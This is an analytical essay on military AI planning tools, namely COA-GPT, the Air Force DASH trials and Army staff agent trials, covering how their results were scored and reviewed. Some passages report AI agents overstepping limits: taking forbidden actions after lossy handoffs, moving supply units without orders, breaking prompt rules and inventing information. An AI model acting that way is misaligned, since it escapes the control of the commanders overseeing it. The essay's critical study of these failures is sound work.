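If the force fought on, destroying four more enemy units and losing four more of its own, the score would still be 170, although most commanders would care a good deal about the difference. The rule also deducts the same number of points for losing the only reconnaissance unit as for losing one of nine tank units, and as published it gives no points for taking the objective.

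Gallitelli compares the system's measures to the body counts of the Vietnam War. A COA that destroys the most enemy units may look best, even if an envelopment could have won with less fighting. The comparison is a little harsh, because the score also penalizes friendly losses and rewards movement. Gallitelli's point about information is stronger. The system assumes that every unit's position is known, treats all losses as equal, and leaves out civilians, morale and the confusion of battle. An LLM could produce plans that work well under these assumptions but badly in real combat, and the precise-looking score could lead a commander to underrate everything it omits.

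Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with earlier programs that used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The best of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario and produced a plan in seconds. For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five COAs and simulated each one ten times in StarCraft II. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan turn out much alike, and the 50 runs for each version are closer to five independent results.

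Without human comments, the text version scored higher on average than all the earlier programs, and the version that also used an image roughly matched them. The mean score rose after each round of comments, and the scores varied less. The best version's mean was 3.4 per cent below that of the human expert, who played the scenario 15 times. If the expert had averaged 200 points, the gap would be about seven points, less than one unit is worth.

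Even after the commander's comments, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the programs and the expert it was compared with, while destroying about as many enemy units as the other methods. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units. COA-GPT still scored close to the expert, probably because it got more units over the bridges, given the scoring rule.

The comparison also has a serious problem, because the expert could redirect units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this coarser control may explain the extra losses, which is plausible. A human limited to 16 opening commands might have lost just as many units, or far fewer. Without that comparison, the 3.4 per cent figure mixes the quality of a plan with the benefit of steering it, so it doesn't measure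 how well GPT-4 plans compared with an officer.

### Two comments written in advance

The paper's claim about human feedback depends on two comments, which the researchers applied to every draft in the same words to keep the comparison consistent. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second was an instruction to send only the scout to control Bridge Bobcat, the northern crossing, and to split the remaining units, except the aviation, into two groups and direct them towards the two enemy artillery units. It also included the game command to use.

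Together these comments give every unit a task: two aviation units attack the enemy's aviation, one scout takes a bridge, and the other 13 units advance on the artillery. The LLM still had to divide the 13 into two groups and write out the commands, but a person had made the main tactical decisions. The score after the second comment therefore mostly measures the researchers' plan.

This also explains much of the fall in variation. The game adds little randomness, so the scores vary mainly because the five COAs differ, and they can differ much less after the second comment.

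The experiment shows that GPT-4 could turn a tactical instruction in plain English into commands for individual units. In Goecks and Waytowich's illustrated example, it also kept the aviation on its earlier task when it carried out the second comment. That is useful because a commander would soon give up on a tool if each new correction undid the last one.

But the researchers didn't need to read a draft to write these comments, and would have used the same words whether the LLM's first plan was excellent or sent the tanks to the wrong bridge. The study therefore offers no evidence that a commander would notice a mistake in a machine's plan. It also offers little evidence of how long a review takes. Goecks and Waytowich say that a final COA can be ready within a few minutes, including the commander's part, but with prepared comments, their test left out the time a commander would need to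 think of them.

The researchers also did not test a bad comment. If a tired commander ordered the whole force onto a bridge covered by enemy artillery, a good operations officer would object, but a system that follows every comment would revise the plan to comply. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) list a lack of critical assessment of human inputs among the known concerns about LLMs.

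Newer models still need a careful reviewer. The best recent evidence is on mission analysis in joint planning rather than on a battalion's fight. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of them. No human staffs wrote briefs for the same crises, so it is not known whether officers would have done better or worse.

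Across the models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that called for inference. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. Each brief also contained several of the errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as fact.

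When commenting on a draft, a commander is less likely to notice omissions than other faults. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models were especially weak at identifying decision points and the information a commander would need, meeting only 38 and 31 per cent of the requirements respectively. A commander who relies on a draft with these gaps may not know which questions to ask about it.

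### Studies with people since 2024

Published studies of soldiers using COA-GPT are hard to find. The nearest substitute is an experiment by Price and colleagues at the defence company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They chose an OpenAI model partly because of the COA-GPT results. Their participants were ten CAE employees, none of whom reported any military experience.

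Each participant used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle to guard a simulated site. The easier sessions had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes. The harder ones had 14, and several could occur at once. Everyone did both kinds of session with and without an LLM assistant, which suggested the next step and answered questions about it.

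The assistant's suggestions were credible, but they did not measurably improve how participants handled threats or how quickly they responded. Participants used the assistant relatively little. It distracted them and worsened their ratings of workload, usability and trust, especially when they were busy. Price and colleagues also saw it produce made-up information and break rules in its prompt.

Ten civilians are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and responding to intruders minute by minute is different from planning an attack. Still, the study tested whether people have attention to spare for a machine's advice. The TigerClaw experiment did not, because its comments were scripted and arrived however busy a commander would have been.

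### The 2026 trial at Fort Irwin

The laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, which ran from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim as cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds. The article appeared during the exercise and gives no results.

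COA-GPT has changed considerably since the TigerClaw study. It is now a testbed whose components researchers can swap, and leaders at several levels of command use it to direct AI agents, by drawing on a shared map among other means. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, considers it a major scientific hurdle to communicate intent clearly to machines across a distributed team of soldiers and systems.

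The map interface comes from a partnership with Hyssos Tech, whose planning product, Sketch-Thru-Plan, lets users build a COA by speaking and sketching. The company claims this takes a fraction of the time that conventional tools need.

One of the typed comments of 2024 had to give a bridge's position as "x: 75 y: 26". An officer who instead draws an arrow across the bridge is less likely to send a unit to the wrong place, and others looking at the map can see the correction at once. But the arrow doesn't show whether the unit should seize the bridge or threaten it so that the enemy moves troops away from the real crossing. If the enemy then abandons the bridge, those two purposes require opposite changes to the plan. A commander who wants an agent to revise sensibly will still have to state the purpose in words.

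Having several echelons on one map also complicates approval. In the TigerClaw workflow, one commander commented on the plan and approved it. Suppose a brigade commander approves a COA that crosses at the northern bridge, and a battalion commander, who has just learned of a minefield there, draws a new route to the south. An agent could redraw the supply route and the artillery plan within seconds. The battalion commander may well be right, but the brigade commander hasn't approved the revised plan. The system would need a rule for which changes require new approval, and a record of who made them.

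According to the U.S. Army article, the laboratory regularly runs experiments with soldiers to study such problems of cooperation, and uses their feedback to shape the system. It plans to examine how generative AI shifts the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs, which new cognitive skills planners need, and how to arrange the workflow. These questions remain open after more than four years of work, though they cover much of what an officer would need to know before relying on the system, including who on the staff still has to understand a COA that none of them wrote.

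## The Air Force DASH trials: more plans than people can check

In a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force tested software that can produce hundreds of answers to a single problem. Officers using it choose from a list, whereas the commander in the COA-GPT study corrected one plan at a time.

Each trial lasts two weeks. Companies and a team of military programmers build tools for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. Professional air battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The trials provide evidence about tactical problems, typically how to strike one target or where to send aircraft after their home base is damaged. The Air Force calls many of the answers COAs, but each is far smaller than a division's plan for crossing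 a river.

The steps come from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The trials have concentrated on three successive decisions: what to do about an object (for example, attack or resupply it), which weapon or other means to use, and what else the operation needs, such as tankers, jamming and a route.

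### Faster answers in the first two trials

DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with the first of these decisions. Battle managers ran a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), writing for the service's public affairs office, reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone, with errors "on par with human error". Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, since the crews did the unaided run first, but it could hardly explain a sevenfold gain.

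DASH-2, in July 2025, moved on to choosing weapons. Battle managers told DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025) that a tool read each incoming task and ranked the available weapons, often with reasons. One said the process had taken about ten minutes without the tool.

Officials gave different figures for the speed-up. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three COAs, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan. The difference is 120-fold if one compares the total times instead. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the recommendations came sixteen times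 faster. Outsiders cannot reconcile these figures without the underlying timings.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The press release described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Claude was less enthusiastic. Within days of the release, the general told reporters that the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible because the weapon is available and can reach the target. Only a reviewer who knows how the weapon finds its target and thinks to check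 the weather will see the problem.

Both accounts can be true. "On par" doesn't specify an error rate, and battle managers make mistakes too. The closest figure comes from Ohlund, who said that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If people and software both got 70 per cent right, a crew that wrote three COAs would produce about one bad one, while a tool that wrote 300 would produce about 90. The reviewer of the machine's output would therefore have far more errors to find, even with equal accuracy.

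### How the best tool reached 97 per cent

DASH-3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans that included timing, fuel, routes and supporting forces. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

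Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately picked problems outside the operators' normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship, and allowed an hour for them. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The true performance figures for weapons and jammers are secret, so everyone worked from unclassified approximations, and the battle managers could not use the numbers they already knew.

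The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The organisers put the operators under time pressure, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The best tools retained all of it. But the company behind the winning tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The time of under a minute presumably excludes that work. In a real operation, new intelligence would keep arriving in mixed formats, and somebody would have to keep repeating the work.

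The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' tools against a typical human result. The Air Force did not release scores for the other six, so an average tool could have beaten an average crew by much less, or even done worse. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. Nguyen may have used a weaker tool, or a plan may count as valid and still need a good deal of work.

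The simulation could not fully represent weather, the subject of Claude's example, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore little evidence of whether the winning tool would have kept an infrared weapon away from a cloudy target. Ohlund's team did not observe any hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant statements from an AI model. That is reassuring about invented airfields, but overlooking the cloud is an omission, which someone checking for invented details could easily miss.

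The human operators wrote sound plans only 48 per cent of the time, so they may also have missed flaws in plans they were asked to review. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but an operator who does not know what a jammer can do may fail at both. The organisers could have tested this by showing operators a mix of good and bad machine plans and counting how many of each they accepted, but the published results contain no such count.

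### Who judged the plans

All the validity figures depend on evaluators' judgement, and the Air Force has said little about who the evaluators were. For DASH-1, Henley mentions an "assessment team" that compared the two runs but doesn't say who was on it. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2. For DASH-3, Breaking Defense reports only that "the Air Force evaluated" the COAs. None of these accounts defines "viable" or "tactically valid". They also omit how many plans the evaluators scored and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

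The definition could change the result considerably, because an evaluator who checks only range, fuel and availability will pass plans that a weapons specialist would reject. Reading one company's 6,000 solutions from DASH-2 at a minute each would take 100 hours, so the evaluators probably scored a sample or used a program. A random sample would work well, but an automatic checker would catch only the faults its programmers had thought of. If they had forgotten about cloud, the checker would pass the same infrared weapon that the planning tool had proposed.

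### The time needed to check the plans

A battle manager faces the same difficulty with less time. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At a minute each, one person would need five hours to review the options for a single strike, while the tool would finish all 20 problems within the first hour.

Smaller batches help, but they also reduce the speed advantage. By Claude's figures, a tool writes ten COAs in eight seconds, while a crew takes 16 minutes to write three by hand, which makes the tool 120 times faster. If an officer then spends a minute on each of the ten, the whole job takes just over ten minutes, and the crew with the tool is only 1.6 times faster. At two minutes per COA, it is slower than the crew working by hand, though it produces ten COAs rather than three.

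The value of checking plans depends on how often the tool is right. The table uses the DASH-2 company's validity figures from before and after its fix, and the best result from DASH-3. The third column assumes that errors in different plans are independent, and the last column assumes a reviewer who accepts every valid plan but catches only half of the invalid ones.

| Share of plans that are valid | Invalid plans among 300 | Chance that ten plans are all valid | Share of accepted plans that are invalid |
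| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 30 | 35% | 5% |
| 97% | 9 | 74% | 1.5% |

The third column is the validity raised to the tenth power, so the first row's value is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Even the best tool in DASH-3 would include at least one bad plan in about a quarter of its ten-plan lists.

The assumption that plans fail independently is doubtful, so a long list offers much less protection than its length suggests. If one fix could raise a tool's validity from 70 per cent to more than 90, then a single fault caused at least two-thirds of its errors, and plans that share a fault tend to fail together. On a cloudy day, for example, every plan that relies on an infrared weapon might be bad. In the extreme case, where the ten plans are either all good or all bad, a tool with 70 per cent validity would give the officer ten bad plans 30 per cent of the time. If errors were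 independent, that would happen about six times in a million.

A battle manager, however, needs only one sound plan, and can start at the top of the list and stop at the first plan that passes. If 70 per cent of plans are valid, errors are independent and checking is perfect, the manager would read fewer than one and a half plans on average. Operators under pressure probably work this way, and nobody should expect them to read all 300.

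But the result then depends on how well the officer checks the plans. If 70 per cent of the generated plans are valid, almost one in five of those accepted by the half-attentive reviewer in the table is invalid, and adding plans further down the list doesn't change that. Raising validity to 97 per cent cuts the invalid share to 1.5 per cent. The companies would therefore help an officer who stops at the first plausible plan more by adding the missing weather rule than by generating another thousand plans.

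### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three decisions in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting forces each match would need. The tools came from different companies, and an orchestrator program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers.

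Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tool, the team finished five or six tasks in that time, or one every ten to twelve minutes. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it may be the most useful speed figure from the series because it seems to cover the whole job, including the human work. A five- or sixfold gain is large, though far less than 400-fold. If the software needs only seconds, people account for nearly all of those ten to twelve minutes, and a faster tool would save little time.

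Chaining the tools also allows their errors to build up. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time, the errors are independent, and no tool corrects the one before it, the finished plan is right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). MASH could have measured this directly, but the analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) and described only early trends towards faster decisions and more options. The operators also served as "expert evaluators" who tested the tools' logic and reported problems to developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software in a fortnight but a poor way to score it, because the evaluators had helped to shape what they were judging.

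A further DASH trial took place in July 2026, as the photographs in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH* (2026) show, and the official account came out in September. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, officials describe a crew under a Space Force leader, rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, and software that compared each run with the baseline in real time. The account gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiment drew on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do, and presented problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face in a campaign, but their answers are much harder to mark right or wrong.

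### Choosing what people see

An operator with 300 answers and a few minutes sees only the top of the list, so the order of the list strongly influences the choice. Ohlund said the tools in DASH-2 could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. To rank by intent, software has to turn a statement of purpose into criteria it can use to score recommendations.

Suppose a commander wants a radar destroyed today but also wants to save long-range missiles for a harder target on Friday. The tool ranks plans by the chance of destroying the radar and the risk to aircrew, so its top five all use long-range missiles. A slower plan that uses jamming aircraft and ordinary bombs ranks fortieth. The battle manager examines the top five, finds them all valid, and picks the best, using up missiles the commander wanted to save. A validity check could not have caught this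 because the chosen plan was valid, even though the fortieth plan was better.

Ohlund has been fairly open about this shift. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the colonel describes a human in the loop as someone who takes part in creating the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person makes some final decisions. The more usual definitions don't make this distinction. They count both arrangements as having a human in the loop, because nothing happens until a person decides. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the 2025 trials, promised in the same article that a human would always be the final decision-maker, as the battle manager with the missiles was.

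In a chain of tools like MASH's, options can be filtered out several times before an officer sees any. If three tools each evaluated ten options and kept three, the officer would see 27 of 1,000 possible combinations. These numbers are made up, since the Air Force has not published how many options each tool passed on, but the share that reaches the officer shrinks quickly with each added tool.

People also filter out options, often more harshly than software does. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft comes to mind automatically, although a space sensor might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A tool that lists the space sensor widens the choice. Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who packages options for a general, and generals have never seen every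 option. But a general can ask a staff officer what was left out and why. The DASH-2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, but the reason for ranking one option first does not show why others were ranked low or left out.

Hiding the ranking to make people think harder is not an obvious cure. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had participants manage simulated uninhabited vehicles with and without a recommended decision. Recommendations made them faster and more accurate. Participants seemed to examine the supporting information more closely when they had no recommendation, yet that information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. (Later experiments on automation bias look at what happens when the recommendation is wrong.)

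Grouping the plans may work better than ranking them in a single list. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, a 2025 paper on software for ground combat, lists how best to group results for a decision-maker as an open research question. For the radar, a tool could sort its 300 plans into four kinds, such as long-range missiles, escorted bombers, jamming followed by ordinary bombs, and waiting a day, and show the best of each. The software could still group the plans badly, but the officer would have four to check instead of 300, including one that saves the missiles.

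## Army staff trials: passing work between officers and AI agents

An Army staff passes on written work, such as estimates, task lists and briefings, whereas the Air Force's chained tools passed one another data about a single target. Each writer on the staff decides what to leave out. In several recent trials, officers gave parts of this work to AI agents. Most of the evidence concerns tactical planning, from brigade to corps, although one war game covered operational planning by simulating a joint task force in the Pacific.

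### Four agents and a missing risk assessment

The Command and General Staff College trial, which set 14 students against two, covered only mission analysis. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Skyler Kepley, a student, wrote it up in Small Wars Journal in April 2026. The pair built their agents on Vantage, an Army data platform from the software company Palantir. They considered making one agent for each staff function but settled on three, and later added a fourth to write the briefing.

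The table shows the chain. Its last column lists checks that were not part of the trial but could have caught the main fault in the agents' briefing, the lack of a risk assessment.

| Agent | What it worked from | What it produced | Possible human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | All scenario documents, doctrine, commander's guidance | Running estimates, tasks, limits, assumptions, shortfalls, risks | Operations officer compares the output with doctrine's list of required products |
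| Intelligence | Main order, intelligence annex, doctrine | Terrain analysis, enemy situation, plan for collecting information | Intelligence officer asks whether the main threats also appear as risks |
| Combined | Output of the first two agents | Timeline, problem and mission statements, criteria for comparing COAs | Chief of staff checks that each listed risk has survived |
| Briefing | The other agents' products, but no scenario documents | Slides | Any officer with a list of required slides notices the gap |

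Weist and Kepley report that the 14 students took about five hours, though the parts they list (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour for slides and half an hour for rehearsal) add up to 5.5. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents. In total, the students spent roughly 70 person-hours, compared with four for the pair. But the pair's two hours include no rehearsal and no separate time for checking the output, which the agents can't take over.

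Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the students', or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section got only 30 per cent because the agent could describe a map but not draw one. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match, so the scores measure resemblance rather than quality. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' mission statement was clearer than the students', but on a strict reading this difference would lower the score, while a mistake both teams made would raise it. They also did the rating themselves, from a single run, and the agents used the equivalent of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

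Identifying risks was one of the Overall agent's tasks, so the missing risk assessment is odd. Weist and Kepley attribute it to gaps in the instructions but don't say which agent's instructions were incomplete. If the Overall agent never wrote an assessment, the Combined agent had none to pass on. If it did, a later agent dropped it, perhaps because the Combined agent's job was to produce a timeline, two statements and a set of criteria. Either way, the briefing agent could not restore the assessment because it had no access to the scenario documents.

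Suppose this happened at the river crossing, where the most serious risk is that the enemy destroys the only bridge that can carry tanks. With no risk recorded, the Combined agent would write criteria that reward speed and ignore dependence on one bridge. The planners would score the COAs against those criteria, the fast crossing would score highest, and the commander would accept a risk that nobody had named. An officer who checked the Overall agent's output against the list in doctrine could have spotted the gap in minutes. The officer might well notice a missing slide at the end, but by then the criteria would need rewriting too.

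A missing section is easy to spot because doctrine requires it, but omissions within a section are harder to see. In one scenario in the mission-analysis benchmark by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a table named seven partner governments. A model's brief cited the table three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". The phrase reads well, but a planner can't use it to find out whose airfields are available.

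### How errors change on the way

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. As in the Army trial, the last agent never saw the sources. 58 per cent of the errors survived when an automatic check of the numbers ran only after the final agent, compared with 16 per cent when it ran after every agent. The first of those repeated checks caught three-quarters of the errors.

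The contrast somewhat understates the value of late review, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, whereas a commander can send a plan back. Still, errors also became harder to find. In a separate test, an AI reviewer without access to the sources flagged 72 per cent of the errors in the first agent's output and 51 per cent in the last agent's.

A military example shows why. One agent records a river as 40 metres wide when it is 55. The next agent uses that figure to calculate how much bridging the division needs, and a third writes that the engineers can cross with the equipment they have. That last sentence doesn't give the river's width, so an officer reviewing it has no figure to check. Early correction can also leave information missing. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the next agent left out the wrong number but didn't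 put in the right one.

A handoff can mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office tasks that they were not allowed to finish until a condition was met, such as a security approval. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. Repeated summarising weakened or lost 97 per cent of such requirements, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 32 per cent of cases. In another test, forbidden actions fell from 85 per cent to none when the researchers restored the full statement of what was forbidden, what had to happen first, who could give permission and what to do meanwhile.

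A staff could lose the condition "no crossing until division confirms that the far bank is clear of mines" in the same way, if the order said only "coordinate mine clearance with division". An officer who checked the order for a mention of mines would find one and might not notice that the condition was missing. The percentages come from synthetic office tasks and may not carry over to a headquarters, but staffs could easily adopt the remedy, which is four fields on a form.

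Adding another AI agent as a reviewer helps less with omissions than with false statements. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and asked AI judges to score the notes against transcripts of the consultations. Depending on the design, the judges scored the incomplete note below the complete one 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where 50 is chance. They scored notes with added or altered content below the originals 79 to 94 per cent of the time. Two methods that listed the facts first and then looked for each one worked better, but still flagged only 25 and 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may have an advantage in finding missing information.

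Templates can also help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models detected missing text much better when a placeholder marked the gap. In a briefing, an empty box headed "Risk assessment" would likewise make a missing assessment easier for both officers and agents to notice.

Another option is to shorten the chain. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss in its chains of agents to summaries of summaries, and removed that loss by having each agent write from the original record. Access to the scenario documents would have made the briefing agent at the college safer, but it still wouldn't have produced a risk assessment unless someone had asked for one.

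The college did nearly the opposite in another exercise, described in Weist's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, an AI system played the corps headquarters above 61 students acting as a division staff. One medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection ran the system. Its own summaries were fed back into it as reference material, and by the third day it was forecasting the enemy's moves five days ahead. Summaries averaged 20 pages, though in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. Weist saw this as a benefit, but also warned of "voluminous but shallow products" and of automation bias.

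The loop does little harm in a classroom, because the enemy is fictional and anything the system invents can become part of the scenario. In a real headquarters, the system could use Monday's guess about an enemy battalion's location as a source on Wednesday.

### War games in which officers questioned the results

On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College tested plans for a joint task force against an AI agent. They had received two hours of instruction, including how to override the agent's output, according to the U.S. Army. Each turn, they entered their units, tasks and locations in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned losses, positions, fuel stocks and new intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports nine full turns in under three hours, compared with one or two for teams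 working by hand. The article also gives a figure equivalent to 900 turns by counting the hundreds of simulated runs inside each turn, but this is too generous because no officer made a decision in those runs.

Each result was 800 to 1,200 words long, and the officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate it. Reading a thousand words takes about four minutes. Turns lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so some officers may have read the result before the meeting, but in the meeting itself the group could only discuss figures that somebody already doubted.

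The officers raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvoes, stopped it from moving supply units without orders, and re-entered the background when the exchange grew too long for the model to keep in context. On the sixth turn, the agent's result showed a fuel shortage that the logistics team had missed at a staging base. The exercise shows that quick review can work, but not how often it does, because nobody counted the errors that both the officers and the agent missed.

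In a separate trial at the college, staff who questioned an agent's result discovered a mistake of their own. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a turn in which a battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The agent's result left the battalion with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent. The staff thought this was far too favourable and asked for the reasoning. The agent cited close air support, attack aviation and artillery, all fully available in the scenario. The planners had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have little effect.

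They then ran the turn again with weaker support:

| Air support | Artillery | Battalion's remaining combat power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article concludes that the agent's logic was sound, but the reruns justify only a weaker claim, that the result depended on air support and artillery and moved in a sensible direction. They don't show that a real battalion would keep three-quarters of its strength. They were useful because they replaced a vague feeling that the number was wrong with an answerable question about how much air support and artillery the battalion would really have.

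The same trial found that long, detailed prompts skewed results towards the friendly side. The staff considered the outcomes much more realistic when a shorter prompt gave only the main effort and key tasks. This matters because a staff that has planned carefully will naturally want to describe its plan in detail. However, the staff judged realism by instinct, and its instinct had just been wrong about air support.

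Officers need some idea of what to expect before they can notice a wrong result, and they may use AI most where they have no such idea. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that students at the Marine Corps' staff college turned to an LLM more readily outside their own specialism. An artillery officer filling a logistics post was much keener to use it than when planning artillery. That is a reasonable choice for someone who needs the basics quickly, but a logistician would have been more likely to notice a wrong answer.

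### A brigade that talked its plan through first

In April 2026, during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade reversed the order of work by having its lead planner build the courses of action by hand before using AI. Three captains on the brigade's staff described the exercise in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The planner worked at a map with the commander and the operations officer. Twelve hours into the planning, the planner put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The brigade produced three orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

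Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that LLMs "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are poor at developing courses of action. Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*. Better models could make that reason obsolete, but the captains give one that would still apply, which is that choosing where to concentrate force and how much risk to accept is the commander's responsibility.

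The brigade let AI go first in the earlier steps. AI tools extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order and drafted a mission analysis for the staff to correct. This helped the brigade send its own first warning order within an hour, according to the captains, or in under half an hour, according to Bell. The staff went first once they began to decide how to fight.

The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate movement) in the wrong order, control measures that did not exist, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. The captains give no count, and any count would leave out errors that nobody noticed. But the people in the room were well placed to catch mistakes like these. For example, a planner who has just said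 that the battalion crosses phase line Green and then Blue will probably notice if the draft reverses the order.

A reviewer at Fort Polk could check the draft against what the staff had already decided. A reviewer of the briefing from the college's four agents would have to check whether it contained everything the scenario documents implied. That reviewer would have to either read the documents, which uses up much of the time the agents saved, or trust the agents. Reviewers may also anchor on a machine's draft, a possibility explored in the Army War College's games.

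The two trials also saved time on different work. The college's agents took over reading and analysis, which take up most of a staff's hours. The brigade's transcript tool saved time on writing and formatting but did not shorten the first 12 hours of thinking. Bell said that the staff used some of the time saved to war-game for a little over four hours on average. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead when defending, whereas a brigade usually publishes them at about the time the enemy's scouts set out. There was no comparison brigade, so AI's share of that gain is unknown.

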